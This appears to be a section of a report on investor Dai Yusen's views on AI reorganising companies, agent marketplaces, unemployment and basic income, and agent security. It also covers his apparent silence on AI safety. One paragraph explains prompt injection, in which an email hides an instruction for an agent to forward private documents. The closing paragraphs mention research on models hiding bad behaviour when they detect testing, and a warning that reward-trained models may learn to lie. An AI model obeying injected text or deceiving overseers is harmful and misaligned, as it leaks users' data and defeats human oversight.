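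A narrower version of the claim, about creating theories, survives. Claude answered a question that people had already asked, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. Creating a theory involves choosing the definitions and deciding which questions are worth asking. Mathematicians had to invent Hilbert spaces, and find them interesting, before anyone could ask about their invariant subspaces. Dai had similarly said that once AI could write the code, companies' problem was knowing what to build. Epoch's finding that models mostly reused existing ideas in research also fits the narrower claim.

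It will be harder to test than the broad one. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but mathematicians usually have to work with a new theory for years to find out whether it is any good.

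## What Dai says about work, the economy and risk

In the interview from May or early June 2026, Dai said companies may need about ten years to reorganise themselves around AI. He supported this estimate by comparing AI to the electrification of factories. He also discussed unemployment and redistribution, but Yopedia's machine summary only outlines his views.

### From steam to electricity

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned a long metal shaft, often just below the ceiling, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The machines had to stand close to the shaft, even if that put them in a bad order for the work.

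When electric motors became available, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shaft, the belts and the layout. They saved some money on power but made their products in much the same way. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of production and spread the factory out on one floor. Dai gives Ford's assembly line as an example of what this made possible.

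In this comparison, a company that buys an AI tool and changes nothing else is like the owner who replaced only the engine. Dai said established companies struggle because AI doesn't have access to much of their data or the context behind their decisions. New companies can include AI in management and software development from the first day, and they don't need sharp divisions between the people who design, build and test a product. He may be right, but he has a financial interest in this view because ZhenFund makes its money from new companies.

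Dai expects companies to adapt to AI in ten years, much faster than factories adapted to electricity. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, and Ford started its moving assembly line 31 years later, in 1913. Abhinav Singh draws on the same history in *AI's three stage revolution* (2025) and notes that the economic effects of inventions often lag by decades. This history doesn't explain why adapting to AI should take ten years. A faster pace seems plausible, since a company can change how it approves a document without putting up a new building. But managers who stand to lose staff or authority can delay a reorganisation for years.

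The comparison also becomes weaker as AI becomes more capable. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI that did most intellectual work about as well as people could help a company plan its reorganisation, move its data and rewrite its software. The ten-year estimate is therefore more plausible if AI remains a tool than if it becomes AGI. The estimate also doesn't imply a date for AGI, because models could reach that level in 2028 and companies could still take until 2036 to make good use of them.

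### What is left for people to do

Reorganisation matters partly because AI speeds up only some of the work. If a company takes 100 days to release a new feature, it might spend 30 writing code and 70 deciding what to build, getting departments to agree and checking the result. AI that writes code ten times faster cuts the 30 days to 3, but the release still takes 73. Even instant coding would save only another three days. This is one way to understand Dai's view that once code is easy to produce, the bottleneck becomes knowing what to build.

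He expected the effect to reach well beyond software companies. He called coding "horizontal", meaning that it is useful in every industry rather than being its own industry, like medicine or finance. An agent that can program can also analyse a laboratory's measurements or automate an office's monthly reports.

Dai said that for agents, "attention is not all you need", a pun on *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. Consumer internet companies compete for people's attention, count their daily users and sell that attention to advertisers. An agent is useful because it can work without its owner's attention. If he is right, advertising is a poor way to fund agents, because a product that people don't look at has little attention to sell. That fits his December 2025 argument that new money would come from the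 work AI completes.

Dai thought people would remain responsible for the results of investments, and they can't stop paying attention completely while they are. His own work shows how this might affect jobs, with senior people still making the decisions and junior people losing tasks. On What's Next in December, he said that agents now gave him a rough version of industry research that he would once have needed an analyst to do, and that he then read it himself.

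An investment firm that hires fewer analysts may later have trouble finding people with enough experience to make investment decisions. Dai saw a similar problem for individuals. He advised people to outsource execution but not understanding, and said they sometimes had to read a book without an AI summary. He also recommended practising on small projects, and described a friend who had built a domain-name scanner, a cat monitor and a health dashboard, mainly to learn how to work with agents. This advice is sensible for someone who already has a good job, but it does not help a graduate who cannot get hired as an analyst.

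### Agents that trade with each other

Dai expects agents to develop in three stages. People first make agents that serve people, then adapt those agents to websites and apps designed for human users, and finally build a digital world for the agents themselves. He thinks agents will trade with one another as they build up different skills and knowledge.

In Dai's example, his agent pays Zhang Xiaojun's agent roughly 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) to help prepare for an interview. About 1,000 yuan covers the tokens, and 9,000 pays for knowledge that only Zhang's agent has. Halving the cost of tokens would reduce the price by only 5%. Most of the money goes to whoever owns the rare knowledge, and someone whose knowledge is already in every model would have very little to sell.

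Selling knowledge this way to strangers is hard because buyers can't judge it properly until they have seen it, and their agents could then copy it and resell it for less. Dai and Zhang know each other, which makes cheating less likely. Dai also mentioned a real case, a person called Guizhang who sells a skill for making presentations through an agent, but one seller is far from enough to make a market.

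He had been more cautious a few months earlier about a simpler kind of trade, shopping through ChatGPT. Discussing Amazon's shares on What's Next, he doubted that it would catch on quickly. People may be slow to let an agent spend their money, particularly when they can't reverse the purchase.

### Jobs and basic income

In his mid-2025 chapter on AI applications, Dai wrote that AI would replace some jobs and create others. He was fairly cheerful about it and pointed out that the average standard of human Go players had risen since AlphaGo. By mid-2026 he said that society would have to deal with unemployment through a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) or by redistributing money through taxes. He still expected new kinds of work to appear, as they had in the industrial revolution, but thought the change would come faster this time.

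Yopedia's summary gives no amount, tax or date for either policy, and their costs could differ widely. Paying 1,000 yuan a month to each of China's 1.4 billion people would cost 16.8 trillion yuan a year, or about 12% of GDP. If AI put 50 million people out of work, paying each of them 5,000 yuan a month would cost 3 trillion yuan a year, or about 2% of GDP, but officials would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI.

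The speed of the change affects how much help people need. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of an occupation retires each year. The occupation can then shrink by a quarter over a decade without anyone losing a job, as long as employers stop hiring. If it shrinks by a quarter in two years, most of the people affected have to find other work mid-career.

Zhang Hongjiang, a venture partner at the Chinese fund Source Code Capital, was much more pessimistic in December 2025. In *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (2025), he argued that earlier technologies had eliminated particular jobs and created more, but that superintelligence would eliminate work itself because it replaces people's cognitive skills. He too discussed basic income and new taxes, and he liked the idea of giving children investment accounts so that they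 would share in companies' growth instead of depending on a fixed payment. He and Dai may partly have been talking about different things, since Zhang meant AI far more capable than the agents companies were already buying.

### Agents that can read your files

Dai has discussed several risks besides job loss, including errors, liability for agents' work and an investment bubble. In 2026 he also talked about security. The open-source agent he described, probably OpenClaw, can run on a user's own Mac, read files and the calendar, and take instructions through messaging apps such as WeChat. A "heartbeat" wakes it at intervals to check for tasks.

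Such an agent's broad access makes it both useful and dangerous. Someone can send its owner an email with a hidden instruction to forward private documents. The model receives the email as text, just as it receives its owner's requests, and may carry out the instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Agents that traded with strangers' agents would constantly process text from outsiders, so Dai's marketplace would need a much better defence against it.

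According to Yopedia, Dai said that security concerns made big companies cautious, while start-ups could "move fast and break things". He treated the danger largely as a business opportunity. He is probably right about the market, because a large company has more to lose from a scandal. But the start-up gains new users, and they bear the risk that their files may leak.

### AI safety

Research for this report found no statements by Dai on loss of control over AI, systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, catastrophic misuse such as help with biological weapons, or regulation of the most capable models. It included a Chinese web search for 戴雨森 (Dai Yusen) with AI安全 (AI safety), 对齐 (alignment), 风险 (risk) and 监管 (regulation). The search did not cover news archives, and much of what he has said exists only as audio, so he may well have discussed these subjects elsewhere.

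The machine-generated summary of What's Next lists AI regulation as a topic, but the clearest remark about regulation in the transcript is about driverless cars and seems to come from the host. The summary of Dai's "Year of R" conversation on 此话当真 lists no safety topic, although it is only a few lines long.

Dai has discussed topics close to AI safety at least twice. In 2026 he mentioned automated research, though in Yopedia's summary it appears only as something investors were excited about. AI that improves itself is central to worries about loss of control, because each new version could be harder for people to understand and correct. He has also discussed Anthropic mainly as a well-run company and Safe Superintelligence mainly as a research start-up, although both present safety as central to their purpose. According to Yopedia, he said that Anthropic interviews every job candidate about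 values, but this appears there as a detail about management.

The simplest explanation is that nobody asked him. People listen to investment podcasts to find out which products are working and which companies will make money. On What's Next, the host asked Dai about Chinese models, agents and pricing, then about the shares of the big American technology companies. As an investor in Moonshot, Dai also has little reason to bring up the dangers of powerful models.

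Some Chinese technology podcast hosts do ask about AI safety. In 十字路口Crossing's *他看到的未来,和我们有什么不一样?*, released on 1 February 2026, the host raised it with Tu Jinhao, an 18-year-old former DeepSeek intern. Tu was worried by research in which models that realised they were being tested hid their bad behavior. He thought Chinese developers did less safety research because they were trying to catch up and needed their computing power for training. The host hoped to discuss safety more often on the show, and mentioned an earlier conversation with Dai, but only to cite his comments on continual learning.

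Being an investor doesn't fully explain Dai's silence either. Zhang Hongjiang also invests in start-ups, and he warned in a December 2025 interview that models trained to earn rewards might learn to lie.
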